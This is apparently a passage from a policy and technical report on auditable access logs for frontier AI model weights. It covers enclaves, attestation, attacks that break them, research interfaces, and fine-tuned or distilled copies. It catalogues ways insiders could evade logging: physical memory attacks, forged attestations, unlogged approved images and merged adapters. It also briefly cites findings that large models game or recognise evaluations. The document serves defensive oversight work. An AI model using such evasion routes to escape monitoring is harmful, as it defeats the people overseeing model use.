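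In 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that would be useful for an access log. The first is a ledger of every machine in the fleet, which a broker could use to reject unlisted hardware. The second is attestation by at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components, so stealing one vendor's signing key isn't enough to forge an attestation. According to InfoQ (2026), the security company DigiCert also provides independent attestation. Apple was still phasing in the protections during a summer preview.

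Involving the second vendor addresses an objection to Apple's original design. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The same objection would apply to an AI company that designed its own chips and vouched for its own log. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, involves an outside company in another way. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, a separate service run by Intel checks the attestations.

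Microsoft built its own key broker for its Azure cloud. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes the broker, which releases keys to enclaves with accelerators, and a permanent ledger of the software that has run in them. The keys decrypt customers' prompts, not the model's weights. The inferencing service launched with Whisper, a speech-transcription model that is tiny by current standards. Slides by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026), still list the service as a preview.

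The Anthropic paper sets out principles and doesn't describe a running service. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 ranked using enclaves to protect weights and other key components as the fourth most important AI security project, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes the system closest to an access log. An enclave would sign a record of each grant evaluation before releasing the result. The record ties together the hash of the application, the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, the time and the output. An applicant who appeals can then have an auditor confirm which model produced the score.

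These records would show that an evaluation took place as described, but not that the agency ran no others. If the agency also had a readable copy of the weights, it could score an application ten times in private and then produce one signed record. Signatures protect the log's integrity, but making it complete also requires encrypting the weights and withholding the key from any software that doesn't sign a record of each evaluation.

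### The cost in speed

The slowdown appears to be small for large models. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran chat models on an H100 with its enclave features switched on and encrypted every message. They found the added delay negligible once the model was about as large as Qwen-32B (32 billion weights). This makes sense because the computation needed for encryption depends on how much text goes in and out, while the computation needed to run the model grows with its size.

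The overhead may be greater for smaller models. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* acknowledged an overhead for Whisper and said the company was working with Nvidia to reduce it.

The H100 result may not fully carry over to the largest models. Qwen-32B fits on one H100, whereas a trillion-weight model has to pass data constantly between accelerators, and protecting those links could add a delay that doesn't arise on a single chip. A developer should measure this delay on its own hardware before promising that the log won't slow the model down.

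The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without relying on a chip maker's honesty. But this is far slower. For models the size of Llama 2, released in 2023, generating the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, according to Rinberg and colleagues. At 500 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take almost 42 hours.

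The rest of the protocol adds little delay. Decrypting two terabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds, and a server needs to do it only when it loads them. The image can send each log entry while the model is working on the answer, so the receipt will usually arrive before there is any output to hold back.

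## What hardware attestation does not guarantee

Chip makers built server enclaves to protect a cloud customer's data from whoever controls the software on a rented machine. The chip makers leave physical security to the company that runs the data centre. But an access log has to capture use by that company's own staff, who can physically reach the servers, administer them, write the software image and decide which images may receive the key.

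### Attacks with physical access

The common enclaves for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX and TDX. In 2025 and 2026, academic teams broke all three with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. KU Leuven put the cost of its Battering RAM device at under 50 euros, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an attack using less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then broke enclaves on newer servers, which use DDR5 memory. The most recent attack is *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

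| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | What failed | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Secrecy of memory and its protection against changes | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of memory, including an attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of memory, including Intel attestation keys | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
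| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Protection of memory against changes; on TDX, a rogue machine passed attestation as a trusted one | Coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD |

Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves aren't meant to withstand this type of physical attack. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so a real fix requires new hardware. Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

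Each kind of failure would damage an access log differently. An insider who can read an enclave's memory might take the key to the weights. The key is only 32 bytes long, so it could be sent out in under a second even under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Anyone with the key could then run any copy of that encrypted checkpoint without the broker. An insider who can forge an attestation could get the broker to send the key to software that keeps no log, and the broker's entry would name an approved image. Someone who can change an enclave's memory might make an approved image stop logging after it has passed attestation.

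All four attacks target the main processor's memory, whereas accelerators hold most of a running model's weights. Keeping the weights there does very little to protect them. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of enclaves, explains that a protected Nvidia accelerator needs a protected main processor, which anchors trust in the attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran programs with no enclave protection.

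The manufacturers' position is reasonable for many customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that servers in a guarded data centre are harder to attack, because someone has to install a device on the machine. But the guards at an AI company's data centre work for the company. De Meulemeester and colleagues include rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who could install their device, which takes one brief visit.

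DDRop also requires control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A company can therefore make the attack harder by barring anyone who administers the machines from the server hall, so that a technician would need an accomplice.

Attestation alone doesn't establish where a machine is, so the broker can also refuse to send keys to any processor that isn't on a list of machines in known buildings. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led from TU Dresden on attacks that silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

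Unless the verifier has a list of the company's processors, an attacker could produce a convincing attestation from one compromised server anywhere in the world. A list restricts the attacker to the company's own servers, but the company's technicians can reach those. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for particular machines. For an access log, that organisation should be someone other than the developer, such as the data centre's landlord.

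### Attacks by administrators

An administrator may not have to touch the machine. Between May and November 2026, researchers published at least three attacks on AMD's enclaves that use only software:

- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.
- *Mior* (2026) lets whoever controls the host machine read and change an enclave's memory or forge its attestation.
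- *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines.

Manufacturers usually try to fix software flaws. AMD includes the firmware version in each attestation report, so a broker can refuse machines that lack the latest fix. But on Milan, the first generation of processors to support SEV-SNP, the stolen secret lets an attacker forge a report for any version. The only safe policy may be to refuse that whole generation.

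A broker also can't refuse a machine over a flaw its owners don't know about. Shen and Qin reported the first half of their attack to AMD in January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. AMD had briefly acknowledged the underlying flaw in 2021, but for those four months a company using Milan would have had no public sign that anyone could exploit it.

Chip makers may never fix some side channels, which are indirect clues to what a program is doing, such as its timing or which parts of memory it uses. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a study that traced the memory use of programs inside Intel's enclaves. AMD regards leaks of this kind as known, documented and out of scope. Side channels are a slow way to learn about two terabytes of weights, but a 32-byte key is a much smaller target.

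### Approved images that log badly

Attestation establishes which image started, but that image may be faulty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer's guarantee as applying to a "correctly constructed" program. An image that never records the account name for batch jobs would still pass attestation.

Settings are a likely source of trouble. A single setting turned off the alerts on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months. If an image reads its settings from a file after it starts, somebody can turn off logging without changing the measurement. The measurement should therefore cover every setting that affects the log, and the image should not allow those settings to change while it runs. The host also supplies some data at startup. Shen and Qin cite earlier work in which a malicious host used unmeasured startup data to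 run its own code inside an enclave.

Reproducible builds let people confirm that an image matches its source code, but they don't reveal faults in that code that the reviewers missed. A programmer could also plant a fault that looks like an ordinary mistake. Keeping the logging program small makes both problems less likely, and testers can send requests and check whether each one appears in the log.

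### Approved images that do not log

The people who control the approved list could add an image that does no logging. Every later step would still work as intended, and the attestation would be genuine and the key release valid.

A public list makes this harder to do quietly. If the company has to publish each image's measurement 24 hours before the broker accepts it, an employee who sees an entry that no team recognises has a day to ask about it. But a measurement is only a hash, so nobody can tell from it whether the software logs. An outsider also needs some assurance that the broker uses the published list. The company could provide this, for example, by running the broker in an enclave and publishing the broker's measurement too.

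Requiring outside approval gives stronger protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that accepts an update only if enough of a fixed set of parties have authorised it. Different types of update could need different approvers. An AI company could likewise require, say, the security team, an independent director and an outside auditor to sign changes to its image list.

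Petrie and Aarne note that an update could also change the rules for later updates, so removing the auditor from the list of signers has to be at least as hard as approving an image.

The outside auditor who signs the images also needs time and access to the source code. A company that releases a new image every working day would send the auditor about 250 a year, and an auditor who holds up urgent fixes will come under pressure to sign without reading the code. If logging runs in a separate program, the auditor can concentrate on the few releases that change that program.

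### Copies outside the encryption

Every large model trained before enclaves could span many accelerators must have existed in unencrypted copies, which can run without the broker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that protected accelerators did not yet support work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

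A company can delete every copy of a model's weights that it knows about, but it can't prove that no others exist. An auditor can narrow the search by asking who could read the weights before encryption, which machines held them and whether the storage service recorded each read. If 200 researchers had access for three months and nobody kept storage records, the auditor should conclude that the design doesn't cover that model. An old copy gives an insider less of an advantage once better models are widely available, so this gap matters less over time.

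For new models, the best answer is to train on protected hardware and encrypt the weights before they leave it. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only specific other devices can decrypt them. This doesn't cover researchers who need readable weights for their experiments, or an executive who orders staff to train a model outside the system. The broker would have no record of a checkpoint that nobody registered, so an auditor would have to notice the chips that the training used.

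### Trust in the chip maker

Whoever holds a manufacturer's signing keys can vouch for a machine that has no working enclave. The broker cannot independently check whether the enclave works, and outsiders can examine only part of the design. Shen and Qin, who extracted a secret from AMD's processors, report that AMD publishes no documentation on how the processors protect it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found proprietary components and undocumented functions in Nvidia's protected accelerators.

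Inspecting finished chips may not be enough to rule out hidden changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single verification technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and a company can't patch such changes after installing the chip.

Requiring attestations from two manufacturers, as Apple has begun to do, helps only if the attestations are independent. An Nvidia attestation adds less to an Intel one than it seems to, because it relies on the Intel processor to show that the accelerator belongs to that machine. Cankaya and colleagues check the data centre's traffic from outside, which removes the need for a processor that all parties trust.

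This is probably a smaller worry than the technicians when the plot is inside an AI company, because the plotters would need the chip maker's help or would have to steal its keys. The risk is greater if the developer designs its own chips, or if the plotters include a government that can give the chip maker orders.

### Guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues' FlexHEG proposal would address several of these weaknesses with new hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small separate computer, called a guarantee processor, between the chip and the outside world. This processor could read what goes in and out of the chip, encrypt it, sign statements about it and, if its rules require, block the chip from working. Its design would be open source, so outsiders could examine it without trusting the chip maker. One rule could prevent the chip from releasing an answer until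 the access log has sent a receipt.

The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see damage to it, or tamper-responsive, so that it erases its secret keys when somebody tries to open it. A tamper-responsive enclosure can also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, because it would reveal tampering with a large number of devices.

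Inspecting a random sample of servers for tampering suits treaties between states better than an access log. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If a state tampers with 1,000 of them, an inspector who checks a random 1% will almost certainly find at least one. An insider may need only one server, and the same inspection has a 1% chance of finding it. Repeating the inspection every month for a year raises that chance to only about 11%. An access log therefore needs either tamper-responsive enclosures or seals that someone checks on every server.

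Neither tamper-resistant hardware nor built-in guarantee processors are ready for AI clusters. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building physical protection into its Versal Gen 2 chips, but those aren't AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If one started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the processor to existing hardware, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be quicker, but the processor would be easier to detach. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

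New hardware also doesn't determine who sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set them. If the AI company owns the chips and sets the rules alone, its chief executive has as much power over the log as before.

### What the design achieves against each adversary

The table assumes that the company encrypts every registered checkpoint, lists its processors, and needs at least one outsider's agreement to approve an image or release a key. It doesn't assume FlexHEG hardware.

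| Adversary | What the design stops | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who can read weight files and start jobs | Running encrypted weights in a private script | Requests through an approved image | Use of a copy from before encryption; requests that a faulty image fails to log |
| Administrator who controls the servers' software | Getting the key for an unapproved image, unless the enclave has a flaw | Each key release; an image whose log entries stop | Software attacks that nobody has fixed; copying of readable weights during training |
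| Data-centre technician | Running weights from a stolen disk or backup | Damaged seals, if someone inspects them | A physical attack on memory with an administrator's help |
| Chief executive with cooperating staff | Approving an image or releasing a key without an outsider | Requests for a new image, a change of signers or an exemption | A model trained outside the system; any of the gaps above, with staff who have the right access |

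In the chief executive's row, the difficulty of unlogged use depends almost entirely on the outsider. Without an outsider, the executive can have the model running without a log the same afternoon, and every attestation will be genuine. If the outsider refuses, the executive has to find a surviving copy of the model, recruit people to attack the hardware or train another model. Training another frontier model would occupy a large part of a cluster for weeks, which is much harder to hide than one server.

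## Doing alignment and interpretability research through logged interfaces

Researchers have a better case than most staff for an exemption from the access log, because they can do little of their work through a gateway that only accepts questions. But they also work with the newest models and with versions that have no safeguards. In the earlier example of one developer's week, research machines handled 1% of requests but used 20% of the chip-hours. A permanent exemption for research would therefore limit coverage to 80% of chip-hours, even if the company logged everything else.

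To avoid the exemption, a company needs an interface that lets researchers do their work without loading the weights themselves.

### What researchers need from a model

Such interfaces were first proposed for users outside the developer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) pointed out that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of its weights. Shevlane mainly wanted to stop users from misusing or modifying models, but also suggested that academics could run interpretability tests on a private model through such an interface.

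In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and conducted interviews to find out what access outside researchers would need. Their findings suggested that evaluations often require only prompting a model and reading its answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, requires much more access. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. Researchers read activations to find out, for example, whether a model treats a statement as false, and change them to see how the answer changes. Some methods also need gradients, which measure how much a result would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

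NNsight, a free software package, offers most of this on a model that somebody else hosts. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who raises three of a model's internal values so that it answers "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher writes the experiment in Python, and NNsight first converts it into a graph that lists each operation and where it connects to the model's calculation. A server with the model already in memory then runs the graph and the model together and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

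The graph is a file that describes exactly what the researcher did to the model, so a server could copy it into the access log. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, which dates from 2021, also lets researchers inspect and alter a model on a remote cluster, but it runs any code they send. A log could store that code too, though a reviewer would find it harder to work out what the code did.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US-funded service that runs NNsight experiments. Remote users register for a key, which ties each experiment to an account. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the service hosts open-source models such as Llama-3.1-405B. It can't provide access to proprietary models like Claude. But its server code is public, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that AI companies could adopt the design without giving up control of their weights.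 NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work on, so nobody can damage the shared model. A company with secret weights would also have to stop users from saving that copy.

*vLLM-Lens* describes a newer tool that reads and changes activations inside vLLM, a popular model server. The tool has run on models with up to a trillion weights, and in a test on a smaller model it slowed the server by only about 20%. However, it handles only the residual stream, the main set of activations that passes from layer to layer.

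Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lets customers fine-tune open models, some with more than a trillion weights, from an ordinary computer. The customer's program sends data and instructions, and the company's machines calculate the gradients and update the model. Tinker offers only LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Together AI's *API Reference* lists a similar interface that can also retrain all the weights.

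| Need | Typical use | Interface that offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and sampling | Testing how a model behaves | Any ordinary API |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how strongly a model favours each possible next word | NNsight, Tinker |
| Reading activations | Training a probe, a small program that detects lying or another property | NNsight; vLLM-Lens for the residual stream |
| Changing activations during a run | Testing what causes an answer | NNsight; vLLM-Lens for the residual stream |
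| Gradients | Tracing an answer back to parts of the model | NNsight; Tinker for training |
| Fine-tuning | Adding or removing a behaviour | Tinker for LoRA; Together AI for all the weights |
| New low-level code | Changing how chips carry out the calculation | None of these |

A developer would have to run such tools on its own machines, but that looks feasible. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows a Tinker-style program sending requests to a server address the user chooses.

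The developer would also have to change some settings. Tinker's customers can download the models they train, which is a selling point for a public service but would open a new route to unlogged use at an AI company. Thinking Machines' reference page *TrainingClient* describes an option to encrypt exported weights for up to ten named recipients. An in-house version could make the key broker the only permitted recipient. Saved checkpoints last forever unless the user sets an expiry date, and a short default expiry would stop abandoned ones from piling up.

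### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Companies that give outside evaluators deep access to a model face many of the same questions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access contributes to each of eight security risks. The study was done for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and included consultations with 39 experts.

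"Reconstruction" in the table means learning enough about how a model was made to build a similar one, and "manipulation" means altering the model itself. "Weaponisation" means using it to cause real harm, and "persistence" means access that continues after permission has ended. A dash marks a combination that the paper doesn't rate.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
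|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
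| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they concern outside evaluators, not employees. None of the eight risks is specifically unlogged use. Even so, the bottom row describes access to the machines themselves, which many staff researchers have today and which the paper describes as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

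Reading model internals has a high theft rating because that row covers both the weights and the activations, and anyone who can read all the weights can copy the model. An interface that returned activations but never weights would remove most of that risk and still support a good deal of interpretability research.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, using environments that nobody can export data from, and making credentials expire automatically. All three measures would work equally well for employees.

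### A log entry for a million forward passes

A log entry for a conversation can contain the conversation itself. Research jobs are harder to describe, partly because a reader can't tell what a job did from the number of forward passes it used. A forward pass is one run of the model's calculation, from an input to a prediction of the next token. A job with a million forward passes might check a million fixed sentences for signs of deception. It might also write about a million tokens of advice, roughly ten novels' worth, because a model needs about one pass per token it writes.

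The entry therefore has to let a reviewer tell these jobs apart. It should include:

- the researcher, the project and the person who approved the job
- hashes of the experiment's code and of the software it ran on
- the checkpoint's hash and the number of the key release
- a hash of the dataset, which the server computes before the job starts
- the settings, including any random seed
- the tokens read, the tokens written and the chip-hours used
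- the amount and type of data that left the server, such as scores, text or activations

The company should keep the code and the dataset as well as their hashes, since nobody can recover a file from its hash.

An experiment differs from a conversation mainly because its dataset is fixed in advance, while each new input in a conversation depends on the last answer. Some legitimate research, such as testing AI agents, also has inputs that depend on earlier answers, so the log should link to full transcripts of those jobs. The transcripts need to include the version of the weights, as in reinforcement learning, because an interface like Tinker can switch a program to newer weights partway through.

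The volume of data leaving the server is a useful but limited check. A job that returns one four-byte score for each of a million sentences should send out 4 megabytes. If it sends 4 gigabytes, somebody should ask why. But 4 megabytes is also enough for a million tokens of text, so the company should store small outputs in full, not just their size.

Activations should also count as output. The PyPI page for the *nnsight* package shows how to convert activations from a middle layer into the word the model is about to produce. In its example, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower yields "Paris". A researcher could use the same method to read a model's answers from a job that officially returned no text.

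### Storing activations or recomputing them

A company could keep every activation from a job in case an investigator wants to see them. Suppose the million inputs are 1,000 tokens each, which makes a billion tokens. If the model has 100 layers and each one passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations take up

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes per token

or 2 petabytes for the whole job. The table assumes that storage costs $20 per terabyte a month.

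| What the company keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer | 2 petabytes | $40,000 |
| Activations from one layer | 20 terabytes | $400 |
| The checkpoint, which other jobs also use | 2 terabytes | $40 |
| All activations for 100 randomly chosen inputs | 200 gigabytes | $4 |
| Code, dataset, settings and hashes | About 4 gigabytes | $0.08 |

The alternative is to keep the checkpoint and the last row, and rerun the job if anyone needs to examine it. If an eight-chip server reads 10,000 tokens a second, a rerun takes about 28 hours, or 222 chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, that costs about $1,100, less than storing the full activations for a day. An auditor who only wanted to check that the job was what the researcher claimed could rerun 1% of the inputs for about $11.

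A rerun may produce slightly different activations even if nobody has done anything wrong, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order when they process a different batch of inputs. A hash of the original activations would then fail to match. Storing the activations for the 100 randomly chosen inputs is worth $4 a month because the auditor can compare the two sets of numbers directly and allow for small differences. The logging software should choose the sample, since a researcher with something to hide would avoid the inputs that might reveal it.

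The old checkpoint also has to remain available. Bucknall and Trager wanted research interfaces to keep old versions so that scientists could continue their studies, and an auditor needs access to old versions too. The archived copy should stay encrypted between uses.

### Objections to putting all research behind an interface

Debugging is slower when the code runs somewhere else. In the original NNsight design, a researcher can't look at an intermediate value while writing the experiment, because nothing runs until the whole experiment is written. The software can catch some mistakes beforehand by checking the sizes and types of the data, but the developers of vLLM-Lens still found NNsight's graphs hard to debug.

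But a shared server can also save time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models of up to 66 billion weights and found that working remotely added a roughly constant delay. For models with at least three billion weights, working remotely was faster overall than using a dedicated machine, because the server had already loaded the model. In one test, vLLM-Lens was eight times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers, a standard library for running models directly. That test may overstate the advantage of vLLM-Lens, because its developers had tuned it on the same machines. Still, researchers would readily use a logged tool that was even twice as fast as their own scripts.

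If the logged interface is worse, some researchers will avoid it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied relatively weak models, even after much better open ones had become available. They suspect that the difficulty of running large models was part of the reason. Switching to a small open model doesn't make the access log less complete, although the company may learn less about its own systems. But if a researcher keeps a private copy of a frontier checkpoint for convenience, the log will miss any use of that copy.

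Engineers who work on the model server have a more fundamental problem, because the logged interface depends on the software they are trying to change. They may be writing new code for the chips or testing a different way to split the model between machines. Much of this work can be done without the real weights, using a model of the same size filled with random numbers, which takes about as long to run and is useless to a plotter. This works less well for models that use only some of their weights for each token, since random values change which ones they use. It also can't show whether a faster method makes the answers worse.

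Researchers may also worry that a log of their code will expose unpublished ideas to rival teams or thieves. The company can encrypt these entries like any others and record each time a reviewer opens one. The research team shouldn't hold the only key, because a team with something to hide could then refuse to open its entries.

### Alternatives to a standing exemption

For work that no interface supports, a company can set up an isolated research enclave. Researchers run whatever code they like inside it, but everything they send in or take out passes through a separate logging program that their code can't tamper with. The log then has the code, the checkpoint, the chip-hours and the complete output, though not necessarily each forward pass. If people can watch results on a screen, the company also has to record the screen.

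Small checkpoints can probably stay outside the logging system. If a model is no more capable than one anybody can download, an insider gains almost nothing by using it in secret, and researchers can experiment on it freely. The company should set the limit by capability as well as size, because a small model trained on a stronger one's answers may be unusually good at something dangerous. Some safety research also needs large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites work that found signs of gaming or recognising evaluations in two very large models but not in smaller ones.

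Some jobs still need a frontier model, direct access and more freedom than an enclave allows. For these, the company can grant exceptions that expire automatically and require the same approvals as any other access to the weights. Suppose a researcher gets one eight-chip server for 48 hours. At 500 tokens a second, that is enough for 86 million tokens, so the exception is not trivial. But the log can record who had the server, which checkpoint it held and that the unlogged use came to at most 384 chip-hours. In the example week of 10,000 chip-hours, one such exception would reduce coverage to about 96%, compared with 80% under a standing exemption.

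### Which research fits today

Behavioural tests and red-teaming can move to a logged interface now because they mostly need prompts and answers. Probing, experiments that change activations, and LoRA fine-tuning can move now too. Tinker also lets researchers define their own training objectives, which can run on their computers while the weights stay on the server. This work makes up a large part of alignment and interpretability research, and a company could reasonably refuse exemptions for it.

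Some projects can work through a logged interface only if it runs close to the model. A researcher who trains a second model on billions of activations can't practically download petabytes of them, so the training has to happen on the same cluster as the original model. NNsight supports training loops in experiments, but a developer would need to test this on models as large as its own. Full fine-tuning is possible through an interface, but each job produces a complete new set of weights that also has to go into the log.

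New training methods, new model designs and low-level work on chips mostly can't be done through logged interfaces yet. They need an enclave, random weights or a temporary exception. These are also the projects AI companies are most eager to speed up, so requests for permanent exemptions will probably come from the teams with the most influence.

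## Keeping fine-tuned, quantized and distilled copies in the log

Fine-tuning produces a new model even when the job runs through a logged interface, and a rule written for the original may not cover it. Key brokers and ledgers identify a checkpoint by its file. If a rule is written for one checkpoint's hash, changing a single weight produces a file with a different hash, which the rule doesn't cover.

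Developers routinely compress a model so that it costs less to run, train it further on a particular task, or use its answers to train a smaller one. Each of these produces a derivative, a model made from another model.

### Quantized copies

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. If the levels are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.337 and 0.284 both become 0.3. This rounding changes nearly every byte of the file, and therefore its hash.

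The table gives the size of a trillion-weight model and the minimum number of chips needed to hold it in memory. Real files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors for groups of weights.

| Bits per weight | Size | Chips with 288 GB each | Chips with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 7 | 25 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 2 | 7 |

A model that needs four older eight-chip servers at 16 bits can run on one of them at four bits. An inventory that lists only the groups of chips big enough for the 16-bit model would leave that server out. The inventory should include every group of chips big enough to run the smallest version of the model that still works well.

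Eight-bit copies usually perform almost as well as the original. Four-bit copies tend to lose a little more, depending on the method and the task, and the loss grows quickly below four bits. A developer can measure the loss by running the same tests on the original and the copy. Rinberg and colleagues report that replay tests can detect four-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output, but a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the copy is less capable. Unless tests show a large loss, the same logging requirements should apply to a quantized copy as to the original.

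An auditor can fairly easily check where a quantized copy came from by quantizing the original again and comparing the two files, if the developer has kept the settings and any data the method used. Some software quantizes a model while loading it and never saves a new file, so the log entry should also record the precision.

### Fine-tuned copies and adapters

Full fine-tuning produces another complete model, which needs its own key and log entries like any other checkpoint.

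A low-rank adapter, the kind of fine-tuning that Tinker offers, is much smaller. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, write the change it makes to a layer as

Δ*W* = (α ÷ *r*) × *BA*

*B* and *A* are two thin tables of numbers, *r* is their width, called the rank, and α sets the strength of the change.

Suppose a layer has nine weights, arranged in the rows (2, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1). The adapter has rank 1 and a strength of 1, with *B* = (1, 0, 2) as a column and *A* = (0.1, 0, −0.1) as a row. The layer receives the input (1, 2, 3).

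- The original weights give (5, 3, 9).
- *A* turns the input into 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and *B* spreads that into (−0.2, 0, −0.4).
- Added together, they give (4.8, 3, 8.6).

This adapter has six numbers and the layer has nine, but the saving grows with the size of the layer. A layer of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole trillion-weight model would be 6.4 gigabytes.

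Without the original weights, the adapter produces only the corrections (−0.2, 0, −0.4), with nothing to apply them to. On a different base model, it would apply the same kind of correction to numbers it wasn't trained to correct. Anyone who wants to use the adapter therefore needs its base, and if the base is encrypted, they have to use software that logs their access.

That protection ends if someone adds the corrections to the original weights and saves the result, which is a complete model. Merging requires read access to the base weights, so the approved software should either block the saving of merged models or register each one as a new checkpoint.

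Each log entry should name both the base model and the adapter. A small adapter can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and if the entry named only the base model, a run with that adapter would look like ordinary use.

Li and colleagues built a service for the opposite arrangement, in which the base is public and the adapter is secret. The adapter's owner releases its key only after checking the enclave's attestation. The service loads the same bytes it checked, which guards against someone swapping a file between the hash check and loading. In 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced exactly the same tokens as ordinary inference in the same enclave and took about 0.9% longer. That figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself, and the test ran on a CPU without accelerators. A developer could use the same method to allow only registered pairs of base and adapter.

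### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers to a large set of prompts. The student starts from random numbers or a third model's weights, and it can differ from the teacher in design and number of weights. It contains none of the teacher's weights, so the teacher's encryption key has no effect on it. Its hash is also unrelated to the teacher's.

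An insider could therefore train a freely downloadable model on a frontier model's answers and run the resulting model on a few chips without contacting the key broker. The training job might not look unusual, because frontier companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes.

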